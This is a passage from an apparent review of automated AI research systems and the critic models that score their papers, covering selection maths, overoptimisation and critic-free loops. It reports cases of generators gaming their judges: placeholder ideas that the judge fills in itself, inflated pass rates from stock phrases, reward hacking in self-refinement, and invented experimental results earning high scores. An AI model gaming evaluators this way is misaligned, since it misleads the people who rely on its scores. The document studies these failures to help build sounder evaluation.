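In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of style at a time. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, in four ways: with phrasing typical of native academic English, with phrasing typical of non-native academic English, to sound more confident, and to sound more cautious. They told the model to preserve the content, and most sentences stayed identical in each kind of rewrite.

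None of the six critics significantly preferred native-style or non-native-style writing. To check that the test could detect such a preference, the team repeated it on 126 papers after telling the critics to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then gave the higher score to the native-style version 6.8 times as often as to the non-native-style version. This makes the original finding of no clear preference fairly convincing.

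Confidence made a much bigger difference. The last column of the table shows how much each critic's scores varied when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly.

| Critic | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.49 |
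| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold, so their decisions rarely changed. Gemini's decisions often changed, in both directions, which is consistent with its noisy scores.

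Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored significantly lower with all six critics, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. The cautious versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedging words such as "may" and "likely" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. They scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automated check of factual consistency, while the other three kinds scored at least 0.963. That much hedging arguably changes what a paper claims, so a reviewer who marks down a cautious version may be responding to its content as well as its style.

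Generators still have a bad incentive, because removing qualifications can raise the score whether or not the evidence justifies removing them. But more confident wording is unlikely to fully explain laundering, since scores rose in Baumann's rewrites even though they added an average of 52 hedging words per paper and removed only 29.

### A test for a team's own critic

These studies suggest a test that a team can run on its own critic. The team should use papers of the kind that the critic will judge and choose them without regard to their scores.

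1. Have the critic review every unedited paper twice. The differences show how much its scores change by chance.
2. Have a model from a different family rewrite each paper without changing any claim, number, method or citation. Compare the numbers and citations automatically, read a sample in full, and then have the critic review the rewrites.
3. Make another copy of each paper and damage its substance, for example by removing an essential control experiment or letting the test data overlap with the training data. Have the critic review this copy both as it is and after the same kind of rewriting as in step 2, and check whether the score falls.
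4. Show people who know the field the original and the rewrite from step 2, without saying which is which. Ask separately which is clearer, which reports stronger research, and whether any claim has changed.

The number of papers needed depends on how much the critic's scores vary when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, reviewing the original and rewritten versions of 60 papers once each measures the effect of rewriting to within about 0.18 points, assuming that rewriting affects every paper equally. With a standard deviation of 1.24, like Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the margin is about 0.44 points, almost as large as the gain that Baumann and colleagues found. A team with such a critic needs more papers or several reviews of each version.

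If readers find the rewrites clearer but the research no stronger, the critic should raise its score for presentation but not for soundness. The most revealing comparison is between the polished version of a damaged paper and the plain version of the sound one. If the damaged paper scores as high as the sound one, good prose can offset bad research in the critic's score, and a system that selects papers by score will sometimes choose the weaker paper.

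## Selecting, revising and training on the critic's score

A research system can use a critic's score to choose among finished papers, revise a draft or train the generator. This nearly always raises the score, but whether the research also improves depends on how easily the system finds papers that the critic overrates.

### Choosing the best of *n*

Best-of-*n* selection is the simplest case, and a formula describes it. Suppose that the critic's score and the true quality of a generator's papers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of *n* papers, then:

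expected quality of the chosen paper = *r* × *m*<sub>n</sub>

Here *m*<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove this result in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* by writing a paper's quality as *Q* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*, where *S* is its score and *Z* is a random part unrelated to any score. Because the system chooses by score alone, the chosen paper's *Z* is zero on average, so its expected quality is *r* times its score.

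| Candidates | Rise in score | Rise in quality, *r* = 1 | Rise in quality, *r* = 0.4 | Rise in quality, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 0 |

The score rises by the same amount whatever *r* is, so developers cannot tell from the increase which column describes their system. In the last column, the system generates 100 papers and keeps one that is, on average, no better than the first.

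A correlation of 0.4 is roughly what the ICLR 2026 figures implied for a critic and the reviewers' consensus. At that level, a system needs 10,000 candidates to match what a perfect critic achieves with 10. (For very large *n*, Reddy M and Karmakar derive a simpler rule, that *n* candidates become *n* to the power 1/*r*². Here it would give 1.8 million, and they warn that it overstates the cost at practical sizes.)

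The gain from selection depends on *r* among the candidates, which can be much lower than *r* among conference papers. Suppose that a critic's score is true quality plus an independent error, and that *r* is 0.4 for a varied set of papers. If the quality of one generator's papers has half the standard deviation of that set and the critic's errors stay the same size, *r* falls to about 0.21. Because *r* is lower and the candidates differ less in quality, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 papers then raises expected quality by only 0.27 of the original standard deviation, compared with 1.0 for the varied set.

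If the critic gives higher scores to papers with a flaw, *r* can be negative. A paper whose test data overlap with its training data tends to report better results, and a critic that reads only the manuscript will probably score it higher. If such flaws caused enough of the variation among candidates to make *r* −0.2, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would lower quality by half a standard deviation, and choosing from more would lower it further.

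### Why a high correlation may not be enough

Under the normal distribution, extra candidates never do harm as long as *r* is positive. Real critics may not behave this way. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Share of candidates | True quality | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
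| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This critic's scores correlate strongly with quality, at 0.93, because the two outputs it badly overrates, d and e, make up only 4% of the total. Randomly chosen outputs have an average quality of 0.31. Keeping the output that the critic scores highest out of eight raises the average to 0.68, which is the peak. With 100 outputs to choose from, the average falls to 0.29, slightly worse than a random choice, because the critic's top choice is d or e 98% of the time. A developer who tested this critic on a small sample of typical outputs would have little warning of this decline.

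*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about errors with thick tails, where very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The score can then be negatively correlated with the goal among the top-scoring items. The paper estimates that selecting fewer than the top 14% is unsafe even with a correlation of 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

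Reddy M and Karmakar tested selection on short computer programs, whose quality they could check by running them. When a simple learned scorer made the selection, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, although the scorer's ratings kept rising. Quality reached 0.83 when they selected programs by the results of running them. In a larger version of the test, quality under the learned scorers levelled off instead of falling.

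Correlation can also make a critic look worse than it is. When language models judged solutions to coding problems, their scores correlated with correctness at only about 0.12. Picking the solution they scored highest out of 32 still achieved 74% of the gain from a perfect judge, because the models were good at identifying the best solutions. Predictions of the result based on rank correlation had a median error of about 4%, while those based on ordinary correlation were far off. Developers should measure how well a critic orders the candidates, especially those near the top.

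Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, derive the same formula and test it on video-generation models. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised the quality of the best available video by 9.2 points on a physics benchmark, but none of the scoring methods they tested could reliably identify that video. In their data, how well a method's scores correlated with quality explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the possible gain it achieved. The rest depended on other factors, as the coding results would suggest.

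### CycleResearcher

The best-documented case in research generation is CycleResearcher, which Weng and colleagues trained on the scores of their own critic, CycleReviewer. They first fine-tuned the generator on 12,696 published machine-learning papers. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The generator receives the reference list of a recent paper, with abstracts. It writes three new papers based on it, including made-up experimental results.
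2. CycleReviewer scores each paper.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
4. Training makes papers like the preferred one more likely, and the next round starts from the updated generator.

Weng and colleagues used a method called SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, and added a second term to its loss. For a reference list *x*, a preferred paper *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected paper *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is:

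*L* = −log *σ*( (*β* / |*y*<sub>w</sub>|) log *π*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) − (*β* / |*y*<sub>l</sub>|) log *π*(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) − *γ* ) − *λ* log *π*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the generator writes paper *y*, and |*y*| is the paper's length. Dividing by length stops the comparison from depending on which paper is longer. The function *σ* is the same as in the loss for the Chicago critics. The first part of the loss shrinks as the preferred paper becomes more probable than the rejected one. The target margin between them is *γ*, and *β* sets the scale. The last part is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred paper, with weight *λ*. Without it, the generator repeated itself and made serious errors, and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

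The loss depends on which paper scored higher but not by how much, so a difference caused by chance counts as much as a real one. If the critic's scores and the papers' quality are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.4, the preferred paper is the worse one in about 31% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.2, the figure is about 40%.

The generator made up its results and nothing in the training checked them against real experiments, so it could report strong results as easily as weak ones. If CycleReviewer gives higher scores to papers with stronger results, as human reviewers do, the training rewarded the generator for inventing them.

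Training raised the average score only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36. Selecting the best of 100 papers raised it much more, to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to accepted conference papers.

The experts gave the ten selected papers an average score of 4.8, which is below the averages that ICLR 2024's reviewers gave to all submissions (5.5) and to accepted papers (6.4). The selected papers were therefore 1.6 points worse than accepted papers by the human scores, although they were 1.3 points better by the critic's.

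This comparison cannot show how much selection helped, because the experts did not score any unselected papers. If they would have given those papers 4.8 too, selection did not help, but if they would have given them 4.0, it helped a good deal, though less than the critic's scores suggest.

The human scores also come from different people working under different conditions. The three experts read only the main text, and Weng and colleagues asked them to look critically at the experiments, so they may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers. But 4.8 is a generous score for a paper with invented results, however good its ideas and writing are.

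### Revising until the critic is satisfied

The clearest evidence that revision alone can mislead a critic comes from college application essays. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays. A language model acting as judge scored each essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. This process ran for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Three people then rated each version on the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

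With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but found that depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or got worse.

The cause seems to be the conversation between the two roles. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings appeared when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the roles saw different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

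The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human ratings were rising by the later rounds. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human raters and current models, so it is not known whether the effect has disappeared. The study also used short essays, and the same model was always both author and judge.

The closest recent experiment on research papers used a second critic in place of human raters. Vats and colleagues took 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, and had an agent revise each one five times. The agent could edit the text, change the code and run new experiments. The guiding critic never receives earlier drafts, so this loop avoids the shared history that caused problems in the essay experiment.

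The guiding critic's scores rose from 5.37 to 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. The Stanford reviewer's scores, which the agent never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. More than half of the gain therefore carried over to the Stanford reviewer.

Both gains are probably overestimated, because they count each paper's best-scoring revision. If a critic's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, the best of five scores will be about 0.58 points above the paper's typical score even if the paper has not changed. Picking the best score cannot explain the whole gain, since average scores also rose from round to round. But the critics did not repeatedly score unrevised papers as a control.

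Vats and colleagues also ran the agent with a fixed prompt and no reviews, and its papers improved much less. This supports the view that the reviews helped, but only the critic that wrote the reviews scored this version, and it would naturally give higher scores to papers that had followed its advice.

Revision fixed weaknesses in execution far more often than weaknesses in the idea itself. The agent resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 idea weaknesses, such as a lack of novelty. *HLER* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that writes economics papers. Over 12 runs, the average score from the system's critic rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision and to 6.3 by the end. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3.

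This pattern is partly reassuring, because a critic that raised every score after each revision would be easier to fool. It also limits what revision can achieve, because once a paper has the expected comparisons and reads clearly, most of what further rounds can change matters less.

If a system revises a paper until it passes, a noisy critic will eventually accept almost anything. If a weak paper has a 30% chance of passing each review, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of six, even if the revisions don't improve it. *LLM-REVal*, by Li and colleagues, simulated a conference in which rejected papers were revised and reviewed again. By the sixth round, only 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted. Scores rose by 0.30 to 0.36 points after the first revision, though some of that rise would be regression to the mean.

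Better criticism does not always lead to better revisions. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on a range of writing tasks. A judge model rated criticism from a larger critic more highly than criticism from a small one, but the resulting revisions were only slightly better on average. Using a larger model to make the revisions helped considerably, even when the criticism was identical. A team that wants better revisions may therefore gain more from a stronger revising model than from a stronger critic.

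Revising against a score can still produce a draft that people prefer, as the blind comparison in *APRES* showed. Zhao and colleagues' system repeatedly branched from its best-scoring draft, so it optimised against the score through both revision and selection. But it was not allowed to change results, which removed the easiest way to raise the score dishonestly.

### The overoptimisation curve

Of the three methods, training on a learned score has been measured the longest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each smaller one, and tracked how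 the large model scored the answers.

Quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the results:

- for best-of-*n* selection, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*);
- for reinforcement learning, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

*R* is the gain in quality, and *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from the language model's original outputs. *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is 1.2 for 10 candidates, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The constant *α* describes how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Under selection, quality peaks at *d* = *α* / (2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

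The *α* part closely resembles the selection formula, because *m*<sub>n</sub> also grows roughly with the square root of log *n*. The *β* part captures the decline, which normally distributed errors cannot produce. Gao and colleagues fitted the selection curve on data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger reward models with more training data gave better results and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during training, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not increase the quality available at a given divergence.

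The same curve describes methods that learn directly from preference pairs, the family that includes SimPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

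*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* is larger than about log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data helps slowly, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

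All these studies used general text and a model as the standard of quality, so the constants will not carry over to research papers. The general pattern should still hold, with true quality rising at first and then falling as optimisation continues. A team that measures true quality at only one point cannot tell whether it is rising or falling.

### What generators learn to exploit

Training can raise a critic's score without improving the output, as tests on problems with known answers show. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with the model's own judgement of its answers as the reward. In one run, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24% to 23%. The pass rate rose like this in three of five runs. The new answers also misled a judge based on a different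 model, which passed 35% of incorrect answers before training and 62% afterwards. A second critic that played no part in the training is therefore not always an independent check.

Reddy M and Karmakar saw a steeper fall when they trained a model against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score rose, while the reward measured by running the trained model's output fell by 90%.

A generator trained to produce research ideas can learn to exploit flaws in its critic that an ordinary test would not reveal. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to propose methods for research questions taken from published papers. The judge compared each proposal with the abstract of the real paper and awarded 1 if the core methods matched and 0 if not. The generator learned to write very long ideas, vague ideas, and detailed but irrelevant ones. It also learned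 to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, decided that its own idea matched the abstract, and awarded 1.

Salimi and colleagues found this by reading what the generator wrote during training. Tests on human-written proposals would have missed it, because no researcher would submit a blank one. After trying more than 50 prompts and several designs, they chose a judge made up of agents that debate each proposal. On 177 examples labelled by experts, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% to 100%. But they had used the same examples to choose the design, and a generator trained against the new judge may learn to exploit errors that those examples do not contain.

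The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights if a system keeps rewriting its own instructions. Wahi describes a system whose revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) appears to describe the same case in more detail. The new prompt wrapped every explanation in standard phrases full of terms the judge favoured. In the same work, a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the examples used to tune it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

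### How fast each method finds the critic's errors

Selecting the highest-scoring paper exploits the critic's errors slowly, and only those that the generator's papers already trigger. Suppose one paper in 200 contains something that earns it an undeserved top score. The highest-scoring paper will be one of these 5% of the time in a batch of 10, 39% of the time in a batch of 100 and more than 99% of the time in a batch of 1,000. Selection does not change the generator, so the next batch of the same size carries the same risk.

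Revision can inflate the critic's score in a few rounds, because the written review describes what would raise it. If a review asks for results on more datasets, the generator may run the experiments if it can, or make up the results if it can't. The damage usually stays within one paper, but it spreads to later ones if the system saves what it has learned in its instructions or memory, as in Wahi's case.

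Training on the critic's score takes longer to have an effect than selection or revision, but the effect lasts longest. In each round, CycleResearcher used about a third of its 4,152 reference lists and generated three papers from each. A trick that appears in one paper in 200 would turn up in about 20 of these groups of three. If it always earned the top score, it would be the preferred example in all 20, and the next generator would use it more often. Over many rounds, a trick that selection would rarely have found can become the generator's normal behaviour.

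Wahi points out that no ranking of the three methods holds in every case, because the result depends on which outputs the critic misjudges. In a second version of the five-output example, the critic overrates the most common output, which is also the worst, and selection lowers quality from the start. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original outputs than selection for the same benefit, so distance is a poor way to compare the two. At the same reward-model score, they gave fairly similar quality. The most useful figure for comparing methods is therefore how much held-out quality improves for each point gained on the critic's score.

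A system that uses more than one of these methods takes on the risks of each. CycleResearcher used CycleReviewer's scores to train the generator that wrote its ten papers and then to select those papers from 100, so any feature CycleReviewer overrated could have raised the final score of 7.02 at both stages.

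## Running a research loop with a weak critic or none

A critic can also be too weak to guide the system, so that selecting by its score gains nothing. The system still produces ideas, experiments and drafts, and the lack of direction shows only in their content.

### Signs of a loop without direction

Some loops keep making small variations on what they already have. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early loop for robot navigation that drifted towards refining its current best configuration. In the logs, such a loop appears as a series of experiments that adjust the same settings. For text, *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) proposes an automatic check that flags a loop when the average change in meaning over three rounds falls below about 0.05 (0 means no change) and fewer than about 5% of three-word sequences are new. DeVilling had not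 yet calibrated these thresholds on labelled examples.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepScientist* that earlier AI research systems often recombined known methods blindly because they had no clear scientific goal, and that human readers found the results naive. A typical proposal joins two existing techniques without naming a problem the combination would solve.

A loop can also wander between topics. One sign is an experiment whose stated motivation mentions no earlier result. Another is a lesson that the system recorded but never used. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the second case, in which a reflection file contains the right lesson but the agent planning the next experiment never receives it.

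A loop may stop before the work is done. Identical results from conditions that should differ are harder to notice than missing sections or tables. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. All eight produced a bias of exactly zero, but the system still wrote the paper.

### Removing the reviewers

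Some developers have tested how much their critics matter by removing them. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that designs psychology experiments, sets up online recruitment, analyses the data and writes the paper. Several of its authors work for the company that owns the system. The system produced three studies of visual memory and mental imagery from one group of 288 participants. Each study took about 17 hours and cost $114, excluding payments to participants.

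Wehr and colleagues then removed the review agents from four stages and reran one study three times for each stage:

| Stage without reviewers | Complete failures | Partial failures | Problems in the other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 1 of 3 | none reported | fewer checks of the statistical model's assumptions |
| Analysis | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | much smaller samples; several separate regressions where a nested analysis was more suitable |
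| Figures and tables | none reported | 2 of 3 | layout errors; data missing from plots |
| Writing | 1 of 3 | none reported | repetitive prose; a narrower set of sources |

One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. The closest comparison is a set of five reruns with the reviewers in place, all of which reached the same broad conclusions. If none of those five failed, all three complete failures in the 17 runs were among the 12 without reviewers, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. The problems in the last column are more persuasive, because they match what each reviewer was there to check.

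The experiment kept the reviewers at the idea stage. It is therefore evidence that reviewers catch mistakes in carrying out a study, but it does not show whether the system would have chosen worse questions without the idea-stage reviewers.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that. In their system, a panel of three agents debates the hypotheses before any experiment, and a second panel debates the results. On ten topics, removing both panels lowered the average quality score from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10 (*p* = 0.003) and the number of acceptable papers from three to one. Each score was the best of three attempts. The first panel also includes an agent that proposes bold hypotheses, so removing it took away ideas as well as criticism.

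The system also normally compares every number in a paper with a record of the experimental results. Without this check, five of the ten papers were acceptable instead of three, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no record. A team that judged its system by acceptance rate alone would have dropped the check. However, the check passed the paper with eight identical zeros because the system had measured them.

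Critics that only see the finished draft may matter less. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), two automated reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford reviewer, accepted nearly half of a research system's drafts even when it ran without the agent that responds to reviews. Adding ScholarPeer's reviews also raised acceptance by the Stanford reviewer, mostly in the first round, so the benefit extended beyond the critic that gave the advice. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) reports that automated judges preferred drafts revised in response to feedback over unrevised ones.

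### A loop with and without one researcher's taste

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of research direction. Their loop runs experiments on how a simulated four-legged robot learns to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The score is the robot's success rate across six obstacle densities, with the densest weighted most. Eleven lines of research run in parallel. Before each experiment, an agent writes down a prediction and the result that would refute it, and neither can change once the experiment runs.

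In one version of the loop, agents consulted kkanbu, a model of one researcher's taste, when deciding what to read, which experiment to run, how to analyse the result and which question to take up next. The model holds 54 linked statements about what makes research worthwhile, drawn from the researcher's stated convictions and interviews. In the other version, the same agents made these decisions from a shared description of the project.

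| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their prediction | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score from adjustments after training | 92.43 | not tried |

The version without kkanbu found its best policy by following up two failures. Its analysis showed that the expert whose demonstrations the robot imitated never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. New demonstrations with sidestepping and braking then produced the score of 90.96. But the system had reached this diagnosis separately in seven lines of research before acting on it in one, and had run four experiments on the same braking reward across three lines. With kkanbu, a failure in one line changed the design of another within a day.

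Only the version with kkanbu tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training. A filter that limits the robot's speed towards obstacles raised one policy's score from 87.54 to 92.43, though the team chose the best of five settings on the same test that produced the score. The researcher's profile lists this kind of adjustment as one of four directions to explore, so adding that list to the project description might have had the same effect.

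Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed predictions and strict roles are enough to prevent drift, and that kkanbu affects what the loop explores but not how well it scores. The experiment does not fully support the first conclusion, because the loop that drifted was an earlier system outside the comparison. The version without kkanbu also had a clear score, an agent that reviewed its code and a project description that already reflected much of the researcher's taste, so both loops in the comparison were well directed. A different person ran each version, which could account for some of the differences.

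### Why a measurable target is not enough

Weng and colleagues, some of whom also built CycleResearcher, responded to aimless recombination by giving DeepScientist an explicit goal. They describe discovery as a search for the best method:

*I*<sub>best</sub> = argmax<sub>*I*</sub> *f*(*I*)

Here *I* is a possible research method and *f*(*I*) is its true scientific value. Finding *f*(*I*) means implementing the method and running the experiments, which is too expensive to do for every idea. A language model therefore estimates each idea's usefulness (*v*<sub>u</sub>), quality (*v*<sub>q</sub>) and value for exploration (*v*<sub>e</sub>) on scales from 0 to 100. The system tests the idea with the highest value of:

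*w*<sub>u</sub>*v*<sub>u</sub> + *w*<sub>q</sub>*v*<sub>q</sub> + *κv*<sub>e</sub>

The weights *w*<sub>u</sub> and *w*<sub>q</sub> favour ideas that already look promising, and a larger *κ* favours ideas from less explored areas. The results go into a memory that the critic reads before making its next estimates.

DeepScientist beat the chosen human methods on its three tasks, by 183.7% at finding which agent caused a team of agents to fail, by 1.9% at speeding up language models and by 7.9% at detecting machine-written text. It generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 (1.9%) succeeded. Three experts supervised the work and checked the outputs.

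Even a critic that is usually wrong can be useful in a research loop. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, the success rate was "effectively zero". If random ideas succeeded as often as those the critic selected, about six out of 300 would succeed, and the chance that none would is about 0.3%. The critic may partly have been picking ideas that were easier to program, since implementation errors caused about 60% of the failures in a sample of 300.

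Someone has to choose *f* before the equation can be used. Weng and colleagues call it scientific value, but the system measures performance on a benchmark, and people picked the three tasks and their benchmarks. People also chose the subject of the robot study. The team settled on obstacle density after preliminary tests showed that changing it hurt performance far more than changing the obstacles' shape or size. A loop that only tries to raise the resulting score does not revisit that choice.

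A loop's next plan may also rely on a metric that a pilot experiment has already shown to be broken. Wang and colleagues describe this as a recurring failure. Their evidence comes from a review of their own system's records and comparisons with earlier designs, so it is not known how common the problem is.

Some systems can detect a broken metric. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system that spent several weeks improving the training of a language model without human involvement. Its internal score reached record highs while performance on an outside test stayed the same. The system then corrected its measure of progress by treating high internal scores as evidence against a candidate, though people had still set the objective.

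Chen and colleagues use this case to distinguish judging a proposed direction from deciding which questions deserve attention. Better critics can help a system judge directions, but to decide which questions deserve attention, it has to notice when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. Accurate scores for answers to that question won't show this.

### Self-critique without outside information

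The simplest substitute for a critic is to have the generator criticise its own work. Chen and colleagues conclude that this does not reliably improve the output unless the loop receives outside information, such as a test result or a retrieved document. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without such feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

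In DeVilling's experiment, three small models from 2024 worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing, revising each answer over ten rounds. Half of the 144 sequences used self-critique alone, and the other half also received one outside check in the third round. With self-critique alone, the average change between versions fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly.

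Accuracy is a more important result than the amount of change, because text should stop changing once an answer is right. The instructions also told the models not to add new information, which would limit the changes. After the outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as renewed progress. But new material gives a model something to rewrite whether or not the answer improves, and DeVilling reports no corresponding gain in accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence that self-critique stalls than that a single outside check fixes it.

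Chen and colleagues note that self-correction still has some value when a model can check its answer against an explicit requirement. They also describe a method that trains a model on its own answers to unlabelled questions, keeping only the answers that pass the model's own check. This improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding, so a model can evidently recognise some of its own mistakes. In research, self-critique might therefore catch the omission of a planned control, but it cannot reveal the result of an experiment that has not been run.

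### The case for less direction

A critic can reject ideas that would have worked, much as NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 rejected a paper that later became highly cited. Even a critic that is right on average can narrow the search if it keeps favouring the same kind of idea.

There is some evidence of such narrowing. Chen and colleagues report that when models invent their own training problems, they tend to settle on a small range that earns the reward. They also cite work in which records of past failures helped agents progress faster but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying a different approach. In the robot study, the approaches kkanbu chose led to the failures that used the most resources, and the best trained policy came from the version without kkanbu. That version produced fewer inventions, but more of them proved essential.

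Loosely directed search has worked best on problems where each test takes little compute. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that Chen and colleagues discuss, a language model proposes variations on a program and an automatic test scores each one. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way, and AlphaEvolve found faster methods for multiplying matrices. Neither needs a critic to predict which variations will work, because the test soon shows which ones do. These results support replacing a critic's opinion with a measurement, but not running a loop with neither. When each test takes a lot of compute, the system needs a way to choose which ideas to try. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing all of DeepScientist's ideas would have taken more than 100,000 GPU hours, compared with the 20,000 they used.

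Testing a random sample of the ideas a critic rejected would directly measure how many good ones it misses. DeepScientist's test of 300 random ideas comes closest to this, but it doesn't rule out many missed successes. Even if none of the 300 succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the roughly 3,900 ideas that DeepScientist never tested would include about 39 successes, nearly twice as many as it found.

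## Keeping the loop tied to research quality

A research loop that runs its own experiments also produces data for a better critic, because each result shows whether an idea worked. A team with enough results should start by training a critic on them, since this ties the critic's scores to experimental outcomes rather than opinion.

### Training the critic on experimental results

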